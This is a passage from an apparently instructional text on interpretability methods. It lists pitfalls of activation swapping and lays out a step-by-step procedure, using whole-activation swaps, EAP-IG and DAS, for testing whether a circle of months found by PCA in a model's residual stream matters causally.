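| The swap creates unnatural activations | Measure the distance to natural activations, and check whether later neurons leave their normal range |
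| IIA is high because one answer is common, or because any swap at the site works | Compare it with always giving the common answer and with swapping the whole activation |
| The model uses the information but not the shape | Rearrange the points in the same number of dimensions |

### A sensible order

The cheapest tests should come first, especially those that could make the later ones unnecessary. For a circle of months that PCA has found in the residual stream, a researcher could proceed as follows:

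1. **Prepare the inputs.** Write pairs that differ only in the month and call for different answers. Set some aside for the final test, including new sentence structures.
2. **Swap the whole activation** at the site where the circle appears. If the answer doesn't change, try several tokens together, since the model may read the month from another position.
3. **Swap only the plane of the circle.** This requires no training, so a success can't come from DAS having searched for an effective direction.
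4. **Run EAP-IG** to find the components that write to the site and read from it. Repeat the search on resampled data and patch the edges that appear consistently.
5. **Train DAS** at the original site and at the components from step 4. Test at least one rival algorithm, and repeat the training on random copies of the model.
6. **Connect the results** by patching only the part of each important edge that lies inside the subspace.
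7. **Test the shape** by moving activations along the circle and off it, and by comparing the circle with other arrangements.

Running EAP-IG before DAS can reduce the search from 180 combinations of layer and token to a few. This saves computation and makes it less likely that the best IIA is partly due to chance. But low EAP-IG scores shouldn't rule out the original site, because a signal spread over many heads may not produce any high-scoring edges. In that case, the researcher can reverse steps 4 and 5, using DAS to find the subspace and then projecting each head's output onto it to see which heads write the signal.

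The researcher should also measure the angles between the subspace DAS learns and the plane PCA finds. If the angles are large, a high IIA supports a claim about the learned subspace, but separate evidence is still needed for the circle in the PCA plot.
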